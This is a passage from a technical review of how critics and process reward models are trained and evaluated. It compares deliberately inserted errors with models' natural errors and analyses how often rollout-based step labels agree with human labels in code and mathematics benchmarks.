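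Those inserted bugs were simple, and nobody checked whether they could fool a reviewer. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison for bugs inserted by people. They asked annotators to make realistic mistakes in correct Python programs, using one to four small edits. They also collected failed attempts at the same tasks by two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the human-inserted bugs, but only 19.7% of the Qwen model's errors and 17.3% of gpt-oss-20b's.

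When GPT-5.2 also saw the output of the failed tests, it still repaired 67.7% of the inserted bugs, while its success on the natural errors rose to 44.9% and 50.4%. This is probably because a program with a small inserted bug is otherwise correct, so the task's requirements can be inferred from the code, whereas a failed attempt may rest on a misunderstanding of the task that only the tests reveal. The types of mistake also differed, with gpt-oss-20b more often missing edge cases and the Qwen model more often using wrong types or misusing libraries.

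The inserted bugs that Choi and colleagues used were easier to repair than the natural ones, whereas CriticGPT's inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones in its test. Repairing and spotting are different tasks, but how each team chose its bugs also matters. Unlike Choi and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues had contractors try to fool a critic and took their natural bugs from problems people had already noticed.

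Choi and colleagues also varied the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert bugs into programs and then fix them, and added different sets of reference bugs to the training. The table shows the share of bugs the model repaired on 127 test tasks.

| Reference bugs added to training | Inserted by people | Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
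| None | 63.7% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| From people only | 67.5% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| From models only | 65.4% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| From both | 65.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Training on human bugs helped most on human bugs and did little for natural model errors. Training on the mixture worked best on natural errors, better even than training on model errors alone. With 127 tasks, each task is worth 0.8 points, so the smaller differences mean little. If critics behave like these repair models, developers should train them on both planted and natural errors.

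In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that one coding agent inserted on purpose with bugs that another introduced by accident, breaking existing tests while adding a feature. Training on the accidental bugs produced better repair agents than training on deliberate ones, with about half as much data. The accidental bugs also resembled real ones more closely in type. However, they came from much larger edits, averaging 4,376 tokens compared with 435 for the agent's deliberate bugs, so intent may not explain the better results.

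The size of the code change is an even bigger problem in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), where the best reviewer's F1 fell from 0.85 on synthetic samples to 0.07 on real proposed changes. The real changes were about twenty times larger and often involved several files. A drop that large probably comes more from the amount of code than from who made the mistake.

Natural bugs also vary widely in how hard they are to find. Mahmud's reviewers missed few of them, but Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied 110 faulty Python programs that had passed the tests the code-writing model could see and failed hidden ones. A model auditor flagged 10.7% of these programs in a single reading. Over eight readings it flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of correct programs. Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised detection by 30.9 percentage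 points and false alarms by 20.7.

Some of these bugs may have been impossible to find from the task description. Auditors from three model families missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs in every reading. For 44 of the 57, two models acting as raters judged that the description did not specify what the hidden tests required. A planted bug avoids this problem if the original program was correct and the edit clearly breaks a stated requirement. A test made of such bugs will be less ambiguous than real work, where it is often unclear what the code should do.

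Newer critics get their known answers in other ways. *Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates review comments for training by comparing altered code with the version a project accepted. *ExecuCritic* (2026) bases the critic's reward on test results, so the critic can learn from a model's natural errors without anyone describing them. Its largest gains were on errors such as wrong imports and crashes. The method needs a working test for every training task, which rules out much of the open-ended work that McAleese and colleagues had in mind. For that work, they suggested training models to insert bugs, hoping these would be closer to the mistakes models make on their own.

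## Do errors inserted by programs or models work as well?

A program or a language model can insert errors far faster than a contractor, and each inserted error still comes with its label. But no experienced reviewer has checked whether the errors are ones a model would make. Evaluators trained this way have done well when the inserted errors resembled the natural errors they later evaluated. In one mathematics experiment, the training made a critic worse.

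### Three ways automatic insertion fails

In a correct solution to the problem of Maya's pens, the pens cost 12 dollars, the change is 8, and each child gets 4. If a program changes the second step to "The change is 20 − 12 = 6 dollars" and labels it incorrect, the label is certain to be right, because 20 − 12 is not 6. An edit to ordinary prose is less certain to make it false. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to insert false claims into summaries of news articles, then read 200 of the results. Depending on the type of error, 14% to 19% were still true, sometimes because the model had guessed the original words it was supposed to replace.

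Even when the insertion works, the edit may leave traces that reveal it. Utama and colleagues measured this by training a classifier on the summaries without the articles, so it could not check any facts. It still classified 69% of their examples correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On FactCC, an older collection in which a program swaps names and numbers or negates sentences, it reached 82%. Clumsy editing does not explain all of this accuracy, since some false claims are implausible whatever the article says. Models asked to write errors can leave even more obvious traces. In early trials for *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), they often wrote in the text that they were making a mistake.

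Synthetic errors can also differ from real ones in their mix of types. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, classified the errors in model-written summaries and in synthetic ones. Models summarizing articles from CNN and the Daily Mail mostly misdescribed events, often when combining two sentences into one. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produced hardly any errors of this kind except by swapping pronouns. On XSum, a set of BBC articles, 60% of one model's errors added information that was not in the article.

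The third problem is that later steps may not follow from the error. If the program changes Maya's second step to give the change as 6 but leaves her third step alone, the third step still reads 8 ÷ 2 = 4. A model that made this mistake itself would probably have continued with 6 ÷ 2 = 3. An evaluator trained on such edits can learn to look for the inconsistency between steps, which natural errors often lack. Chi and Wang's program avoids this by recomputing everything after the corrupted step.

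A model inserted the errors in PRMBench, and the later steps may not carry those errors forward. Song and colleagues report that its solutions average 13.4 steps, with the first error at step 7.8 and 2.1 wrong steps in all. So on average between five and six steps follow the first error, and only about one of them counts as wrong. This evidence is indirect, because a step that reasons correctly from a wrong number might count as correct.

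### Inserted errors against human labels

Goyal and Durrett directly compared synthetic errors with human labels by training checkers to decide whether an article supports a summary. They used three kinds of training data. The first came from FactCC's editing rules. For the second, a model paraphrased correct summaries and the researchers took its tenth-best attempt, which is more likely to contain an error. They made separate versions of these two for each news collection, with 40,000 to 50,000 examples per version. The third was 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words.

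The tests used real summaries with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported summaries, so guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover three checker designs.

| Training data | Tested on XSum | Tested on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inserted by rules | 51–54% | 72–77% |
| Errors from a paraphrasing model | 52–54% | 64–72% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | 66–79% | 56% at best |

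On XSum, the checkers trained on artificial errors did barely better than guessing, and checkers trained on a much smaller set of human labels easily beat them. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the checkers trained on artificial errors did better. The human-labelled examples came from the same pool as the XSum test, so their mix of errors matched that test but not the CNN and Daily Mail one. The checkers trained on artificial errors scored over 90% on held-out examples of the same artificial kind, but that is little evidence of how they would do on real summaries.

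The human labels also marked individual words, rather than only judging whether each summary was supported. One design scored 78.7% on XSum when it learned from the marked words and 70.9% when it learned only whether each summary was supported. Inserted errors provide this detail without human labeling, since the program knows which words it changed, but here the detail did not make up for inserting the wrong kinds of error.

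Better methods of inserting errors produce better checkers. Utama and colleagues gave their model a true summary with some phrases blanked out and a list of phrases from the article with the right answers removed. The model had learned to fill such gaps plausibly, so it wrote fluent sentences that were usually false. They added 100,000 of these examples to a checker's general training and tested it on four sets of real summaries. The checker averaged 74.2%, compared with 69.0% when the extra examples came from FactCC, although both sets of examples drew on the same news collection. The checker trained with FactCC's examples did little better than guessing on summaries that copied most of their wording from the article, because it tended to approve them.

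The extra 5 points came even though 14% to 19% of the insertions that the team checked had faulty labels. A cleaner set of less realistic errors helped less. Utama and colleagues also tried 100,000 examples that people had written to fool language models, mostly about Wikipedia text. These raised the average only from 51.4% to 53.2%, so human authorship did not help much when the task was different.

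### Inserted errors against a model's labels

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared inserted errors with natural ones in mathematics, but used no human labels for training. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, on critiques it had written. In one version, the model inserted a bug into a correct solution and critiqued the result. In the second, it critiqued unaltered solutions by seven models without help. In the third, it critiqued such solutions after studying a correct reference solution. All three versions used the same pool of problems and solutions.

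Tang and colleagues measured how often the trained critic, given a solution, ended up with a correct one. The rate for the untrained model was 53.0%. Training on up to 170,000 critiques raised it to 55.1% when the model had written them unaided and 58.3% when it had used reference solutions. Training on inserted bugs lowered it to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to the bugs, which were repetitive and mostly basic arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

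A study of computer-use agents, models that operate a computer by clicking and typing, came out the other way. The critic in *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sees the task, the history, a screenshot and the agent's next action, and judges whether the action is right. Recorded demonstrations contain almost no wrong actions, so the team wrote rules that spoil correct ones by imitating failures they had seen in agents:

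- The agent types before clicking on the text field, or repeats a click that has already worked.
- An unexpected screen appears and the agent does anything except go back.
- The agent stops too early, or carries on after finishing.
- The agent clicks on the wrong element.

GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and the team dropped any example where the model disagreed with the label. They then trained two critics from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read screenshots. Each critic was trained on 50,000 correct actions. One was also trained on 50,000 inserted errors, and the other was also trained on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong.

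The test errors were natural: Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed the actions, and human experts judged each one. A test made with the same rules would have favoured the first critic. Half of the 738 test actions were right and half were wrong, so the last two columns of the table can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 that the team reports. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not ProcessBench's measure.

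| Wrong actions used in training | Accuracy | F1 | Right actions approved | Wrong actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.3% | 66.2 | 302 of 369 | 128 of 369 |
| Judged wrong by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3 | 339 of 369 | 70 of 369 |
| Inserted by rules | 60.0% | 69.4 | 334 of 369 | 109 of 369 |

The critic trained on inserted errors scored highest on both accuracy and F1. The critic trained on GPT-4o's labels had lower accuracy than the untrained model, though not lower F1, and the team concludes that those labels were very noisy. But the gain from inserted errors over no training is only 13 actions, which could be due to chance.

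Both critics look worse in the last two columns. These columns are labeled correctly only if F1 treats a right action as the positive case; if it treats a wrong action as positive, they swap. The first is more likely, because general-purpose models are known to approve too much in this task. If so, both kinds of training made the critic more lenient, and the critic trained on inserted errors caught fewer wrong actions than the untrained model. This isn't visible in F1, since a critic that approved everything would score 66.7. Inserted errors worked better than GPT-4o's labels, but this comparison is weak evidence that they taught the critic to find mistakes.

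The finished critic was trained on about 310,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was much higher, at 68.0%, about the same as GPT-5's. When it checked another agent's actions before they took effect, that agent's success rate on a set of desktop tasks rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

The two studies disagree about whether inserted errors work better than a model's unaided labels. Their tasks differ too much to establish why, but the choice of errors is a plausible reason. Wu, Xie and colleagues copied failures they had observed, while Tang and colleagues let a model choose which bugs to insert, and it chose easy ones. CriticGPT's contractors had to insert bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed.

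### Why matching the errors may not be enough

If unrealistic errors were the only problem, a program that reproduced natural errors exactly should solve it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues came close to building such a program, but they wanted models to notice and fix mistakes in their own work as they went along. Their experiment therefore tests self-correction rather than a separate critic.

Researchers trained three small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four inserted errors. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The training objective excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to recognise and correct errors without learning to produce them. The researchers also trained a second copy of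 each model on only error-free solutions.

The team designed the errors after studying models' natural mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check how well the inserted errors matched, they took 100 multiplication solutions in which a clean-trained model had gone wrong and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the step where each mistake occurred. For 95% to 99% of the mistakes, depending on the model, at least one generated error was identical to the natural one. For 70% of the Qwen model's mistakes, more than 15% of the generated errors were identical.

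The training still did little for accuracy. It added less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it added about 10 points for two models and nothing for the third. To see why, the team cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained models continue. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a copy of it trained on clean solutions. For the Gemma model in multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%.

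The Qwen model had the best result, recognising 78% of natural errors in multiplication. It corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of inserted ones. In a quarter of the failures, it wrote the same wrong step again.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues attribute the failure to where the program placed the errors. It made the right errors but chose steps at random, and a competent model would have got most of those steps right. An error inserted at such a step conflicts with the model's own predictions, and the model can learn to flag that mismatch. A natural error occurs where the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so there is no mismatch to flag. This would also explain why the Qwen model repeated its mistakes.

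A separate critic may not share the writer's blind spots, so these numbers do not apply directly to critics. It is more likely to share them when the critic and the writer come from the same base model, as in the OS-Oracle test. For such a critic, it would make sense to copy the form of the writer's errors and also to insert them at steps where the writer often goes wrong.

### Do PRMs rank the same on inserted and natural errors?

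Inserted errors could still be good enough for testing evaluators, even if they are poor for training them. PRMBench and ProcessBench allow a rough check, because several PRMs have scores on both.

Song and colleagues built PRMBench by giving GPT-4o correct solutions from PRM800K and asking it to rewrite them with one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. A ninth category has only correct solutions. People checked only 10% of the items and accepted a little over 92% of the edits they saw, so perhaps one item in thirteen is faulty. The main score is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. People scored 83.8, and the best model in the original tests scored 68.8.

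Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, list scores on both benchmarks for 11 PRMs, including two of their own. One of the 11, Skywork-PRM-7B, has to be left out at first because Song and colleagues give its PRMBench score as 65.1 in one place and 36.2 in another. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

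Here $d$ is the difference between a PRM's two ranks and $n$ is the number of PRMs. $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the remaining ten PRMs, the squared differences add up to 34, so $\rho$ is 0.79. With Skywork-PRM-7B included, $\rho$ is 0.81 or 0.65, depending on which of that model's scores is right.

Most of this agreement comes from the top three PRMs, which are the same on both lists, although the first two swap places. Among the other seven, the correlation is only 0.43. Two PRMs from the RLHFlow project come sixth and seventh on PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, but last on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones.

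The scoring may explain some of that drop. On PRMBench, one of the RLHFlow PRMs accepted 95% of correct steps but flagged only 13% of wrong ones. ProcessBench uses a harmonic mean, which is low when the two rates are this unequal. PRMBench uses an average, which gave this PRM 54.2, slightly above the 50 for random guessing. The two benchmarks also define errors differently. PRMBench counts redundant steps as flaws, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of the ten on natural errors, scored only 49.0 on those. PRMBench scores therefore seem to separate strong PRMs from weak ones, but they are poor predictors of which of two weaker PRMs will find more natural errors.

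## How do rollouts label a step, and when are they wrong?

Unlike inserted errors, which come with labels, natural errors have to be found. Rollouts can find them without anyone reading the solution. The developer needs only a problem with a known answer and a completer, the model that continues the solution from each step. The label records whether this completer can still reach the answer, which often differs from whether the step is correct.

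### The method

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times.

The team had models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write 15 solutions each to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, and removed duplicates. To label each step, they gave the completer the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer, an open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote N = 8 continuations, each ending in a final answer. A program compared these answers with the known one. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

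There are two ways to turn the N answers into a label:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer that rollout $j$ reaches, $a^*$ is the known answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches $a^*$, and the soft label is the share of rollouts that do.

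In the problem of Maya's pens, step 2 wrongly gives the change as 6 dollars. Most rollouts from there will divide 6 by 2 and answer 3. If two of the eight recompute the change as 20 − 12 = 8 and reach the correct answer, 4, the soft label is 2/8, or 0.25. The hard label is 1, so the hard rule marks the incorrect step as correct.

A rollout label judges the whole solution so far, not just the latest step. Step 3 in the pen solution, 6 ÷ 2 = 3, is correct arithmetic, but a rollout that starts after it will usually fail because it builds on the wrong change calculated earlier. Zhang and colleagues, who labelled their data in the same way, therefore dropped every step after the first one with no successful rollout.

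### Why more rollouts or a stronger completer may not help

Let $p$ be the chance that one rollout from a step reaches the known answer. If the rollouts are independent, the hard rule marks the step as correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a step is wrong but the completer still reaches the correct answer 20% of the time, the hard rule with eight rollouts marks the step as correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The rule can also reject a correct step when the problem is hard. If the completer reaches the correct answer only 10% of the time from such a step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the rule marks the step as wrong about 43% of the time.

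More rollouts reduce the second kind of mistake and increase the first:

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step marked correct (p = 0.2) | Correct step marked wrong (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 3% |

With enough rollouts, the hard rule accepts any step from which the completer has even a small chance of success. For a capable model on an ordinary problem, these include most wrong steps.

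A stronger completer has the same effect. If it reaches the right answer from a wrong step 50% of the time and from a correct step 40% of the time, eight rollouts mark the wrong step as correct 99.6% of the time and the correct step as wrong 1.7% of the time. A weaker completer marks fewer wrong steps as correct but more correct steps as wrong.

Soft labels avoid the any-success rule, but they can still be higher for a wrong step than for a correct one. In the example, rollouts from the wrong step succeed more often because it belongs to an easier problem. Even with unlimited rollouts, the soft labels would be 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.1 for the correct one.

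Soft labels are also noisy when there are few rollouts. If $p$ is 0.5, eight rollouts produce two or fewer successes, or six or more, about 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the rollouts could give a different number of successes, so a PRM trained to match the observed share may learn chance variation.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a completer repairing a wrong step. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution correctly writes (x + y)(x − y) = 133, but then factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130. The weaker completer gets fractions for x and y and gives a wrong answer. The stronger one uses the fact that x and y should be whole numbers to find the factors 19 × 7, and reaches the correct answer of 205. The weaker completer's rollout therefore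 counts against the wrong step, but the stronger one's gets it marked as correct.

A rollout can also reach the right answer without sound reasoning. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues made such questions open-ended to discourage guessing. Conversely, if the reference answer is wrong, correct rollouts count as failures. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that adding some synthetic mathematics problems to their training data made their PRM considerably worse, and they suspect that many of these problems had wrong reference answers or no solution.

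Other errors never affect the final answer. A solution may rely on a general formula guessed from three cases, and the guess may happen to be correct. Rollouts that use the formula will then succeed, giving the unjustified step a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1. Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation that their method does not remove. Such mislabeling matters most on hard problems, where solutions with correct answers more often contain a faulty step.

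### Chance of success and correctness

Zhang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because rollouts measure the wrong thing. In their view, a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, which has a definite answer, but rollouts estimate the chance of reaching the right answer later. Training a PRM on rollout labels therefore turns it into something close to a value model, which is a model that predicts this chance.

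Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, put the same objection differently. Whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it, but its rollout label does. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured this dependence by having two completers, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, label the same 1,000 solutions with the hard rule. The completers gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. When two yes-or-no labels differ, one must be wrong, so the completers' average error rate was at least 10.5%. It was probably higher, because they could also agree on a wrong label.

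The solutions in that experiment imitated reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves. Yang and colleagues argue that self-correction makes rollout labels less reliable, because a completer that checks its work will repair more wrong steps. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that when a long solution revises earlier work, a checker that judges each step on its own can flag a different step from the one rollouts identify as the failure. For example, if a solution makes a sign error and fixes it three steps later, a person would mark the error, but it may barely change the chance of success.

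The objection is weaker when a program searches for a solution and must choose which step to continue from. The chance of success is a sensible guide there, since a true statement that leads nowhere is not worth pursuing. *Math-Shepherd* justifies its definition by saying that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. Human labels don't always measure truth alone either, since Uesato's labellers also marked steps that had to be undone before the solution could succeed. But a critic or PRM meant to point out mistakes should flag 20 − 12 = 6 even if most models would recover from it.

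The distinction also affects how to combine step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores based on rollouts already account for the rest of the solution, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. A three-step solution with an 80% chance of success after every step would score 0.51. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels chose answers better using only the last step's score, while PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum. This suggests that the two kinds of PRM learned to predict different things.

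### Tests of hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

*Math-Shepherd* found that soft labels moved closer to human labels as N grew, while hard labels did not. But PRMs trained on the two kinds performed about equally well, and the team chose hard labels mainly because they fit the usual way of training a language model.

In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 problems, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from every step. The PRM trained on hard labels and the one trained on soft labels both had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench.

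The result changed when Zhang and colleagues cleaned the data. From 3 million labelled solutions, they kept the 1.5 million in which a judge model and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. On this smaller set, hard labels clearly beat soft ones at locating errors and at choosing answers. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference before. They also point out that soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart, and that eight rollouts give only a rough estimate.

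This test somewhat favors hard labels. The filter used the hard rule to locate the error, so it removed exactly the solutions in which the hard labels disagreed with the judge. The soft labels kept their variation, and a correct step could still have a label of 1/8. The experiment therefore shows only that hard labels are better after this kind of filtering.

A developer can also require more than one successful rollout before labeling a step correct. In the earlier example, requiring at least two successes out of eight lowers the chance of accepting the wrong step from 83% to 50%, but raises the chance of rejecting the correct step from 43% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on their 3 million solutions. The PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend labeling a step correct if any rollout succeeds. On their data, rejecting correct steps on hard problems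 seems to have done more harm than accepting wrong steps that a rollout later repaired.

Isolated successes are still not good evidence that a step is correct. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a public set of about 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 rollouts per step. The set uses the any-success rule, which labels only 3.6% of the steps as wrong. They trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. One quarter contained the solutions with the lowest success rates, and another favoured solutions with both correct and wrong steps. The shares of wrong steps were similar, at 12.6% in the low-success quarter and 11.0% in the mixed one, but the average success rates were 60% and 72%.

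The mixed quarter produced the better PRM. Li and colleagues conclude that many steps with only a few successes in 16 are wrong, and that the completer reached the answer by accident or by correcting the error later. The evidence is indirect because people did not check the labels, and the two quarters differed in other ways. The low-success quarter still produced a better PRM than a random quarter, probably because it had more wrong steps.

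Both findings make sense if the right threshold depends on the problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, use a threshold that adjusts to difficulty. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and mark the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. (Their rates also weight each rollout by how probable the completer found its text.)

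Suppose the completer solves the easy problem 80% of the time from scratch and the hard one 8% of the time. The wrong step then has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and the correct step has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.08, or 1.25. A cut-off between these two ratios labels both steps correctly, which no single cut-off on the success rate could do, because the wrong step has the higher success rate.

Sun and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 after comparing these ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked as wrong still had at least one successful rollout, and correct steps became more common as the ratio rose. According to them, almost any threshold between 0 and 1 would have separated correct steps from wrong ones better than the any-success rule. However, they chose and evaluated the threshold on the same steps. A relative threshold also still accepts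 an error that the completer nearly always repairs.

### How often the labels are right

Several teams have checked hard rollout labels against human ones. The results range from encouraging to poor.

| Who checked | What they checked | Completers | Labels that matched the human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 160 steps from GSM8K solutions | Llama 2 70B | 86% of steps |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Steps from 50 PRM800K problems | Four models, 7B to 72B | 78–85% of steps |
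| Xie and colleagues | Steps from the PRM800K test set | Seven Qwen2.5 models, 1.5B to 32B | 61–67% of steps |
| Ding and colleagues | 3,400 ProcessBench solutions | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44% and 48% of solutions |

The 86% accuracy in *Math-Shepherd* is for four rollouts per step, half as many as the team used to label the training data, and a completer ten times the size of the one used there. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which the team attributes to wrong steps being marked as correct, as the formula predicts. The test covered only 160 steps, so the margin of error is about five points either way. Still, the method clearly beat two older automatic methods that compared each step with a reference solution. Those reached between 61% and 76%, while rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%.

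The *Math-Shepherd* completers were trained on the same problems they were tested on. When a completer was trained without those problems, its labels were much further from the human ones. *Math-Shepherd* concludes that a completer should learn the questions in advance. Labels for problems that are new to the completer are therefore likely to fall below the 86% accuracy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used eight rollouts per step. Two completers with 7 billion parameters labeled 78.2% and 80.1% of the steps correctly, and two with 70 billion or more labeled 83.4% and 84.7% correctly. The larger completers, about ten times the size, were therefore three to seven points more accurate. The weak and strong completers made different mistakes. When a weak and a strong completer agreed on a step, their label was right about 94% of the time, though this figure excludes the steps on which they disagreed.

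Xie and colleagues found no such benefit from size. Their general-purpose completers with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters got 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% of the labels right. Their four mathematics models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, got 64.6% to 66.5% right. They also report that the gap to human labels remained however many rollouts they used.

### When labels come too early or too late

To look more closely at where the mistakes occur, Ding and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step of the ProcessBench solutions, marked the first step from which no rollout succeeded as the error, and compared it with the experts' verdict. They also measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch in 16 attempts.

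Some labels marked an error too early, either before the real error or in a solution that had none. These labels were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved, where all eight rollouts can easily fail even when every step so far is correct.

Other labels marked the error too late, or the rollouts missed it altogether. This happens when the completer corrects the first mistake, so the step counts as correct and the rollouts start to fail only after further mistakes. Late labels from the Qwen mathematics model, which is good at correcting errors, were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while those from the weaker Llama model were spread more evenly.

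Overall, the labels were most accurate on problems that the completer usually solved. They still placed some errors on these problems at the wrong step, usually too late, and small misses were more common than large ones. Solutions in which every step had at least one successful rollout were also less likely to contain a hidden error on these problems than on problems that were hard for the completer.

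Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability has to match the difficulty of the problem. A very strong model may solve an easy problem despite mistakes in the earlier steps, so its rollouts don't show which steps are wrong, while a very weak model may fail on an olympiad problem even after several correct steps. A dataset that covers both grade-school and olympiad problems will therefore contain many bad labels if a single completer labels every problem.

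### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from what each team counted. Ding and colleagues counted a solution as correctly labeled only if the rollouts found the exact first error, or correctly found none, so a single wrong label can make the whole solution count as a failure. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, all the labels in a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time. That is close to their result, although they used harder problems and different completers.

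Measured accuracy also depends on the share of wrong steps in the test. Suppose a completer marks 5% of correct steps as wrong and 60% of wrong steps as correct. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, its labels are 89.5% accurate, slightly worse than calling every step correct. If half the steps are wrong, its labels are 67.5% accurate. Two teams could report very different accuracies for equally good labels, which is a reason to prefer separate error rates for correct and wrong steps.

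The steps also differed, since PRM800K has harder problems than GSM8K and most of its solutions are convincing wrong answers. A correct step in PRM800K can also be labeled negative because the step is too hard to check, and no number of rollouts could reproduce that label.

None of this fully explains why Wang, Liu and colleagues found 78% to 85% on PRM800K while Xie and colleagues found 61% to 67%. The first team used only 50 problems, and the two samples may have contained different shares of wrong steps. The two tests also used mostly different completers, but model size cannot be the main reason for the gap, because the 7-billion-parameter models in the first test did much better than the 32-billion-parameter model in the second.

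## Which labels best teach a model to locate errors in mathematics?

To test how much a PRM learns from each kind of label, researchers can train the same base model on each and see how many natural errors it finds. This is more direct than checking the labels against human ones, which only measures their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, published the fullest such test in January 2025. Human labels gave the best results, followed by judge labels and then rollout labels, but only the comparison between judge and rollout labels kept everything else the same.

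### Four training sets, one base model

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, separately on four datasets. The first was the public *Math-Shepherd* dataset. For the second, Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote new solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models supplied the rollouts. The third used the same solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, judged each step. The fourth was PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench.

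| Training data | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollout labels, the team's own | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge labels, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

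The model trained on the team's own rollout labels did best on grade-school problems. On the two olympiad-level sets, it scored less than half as high as the model trained on human labels. The average understates this weakness because it gives the 400 GSM8K solutions the same weight as the 1,000 in each of the other sets. Weighting every solution equally would increase the lead of judge labels over rollout labels on the same solutions from 6.4 points to about 10.

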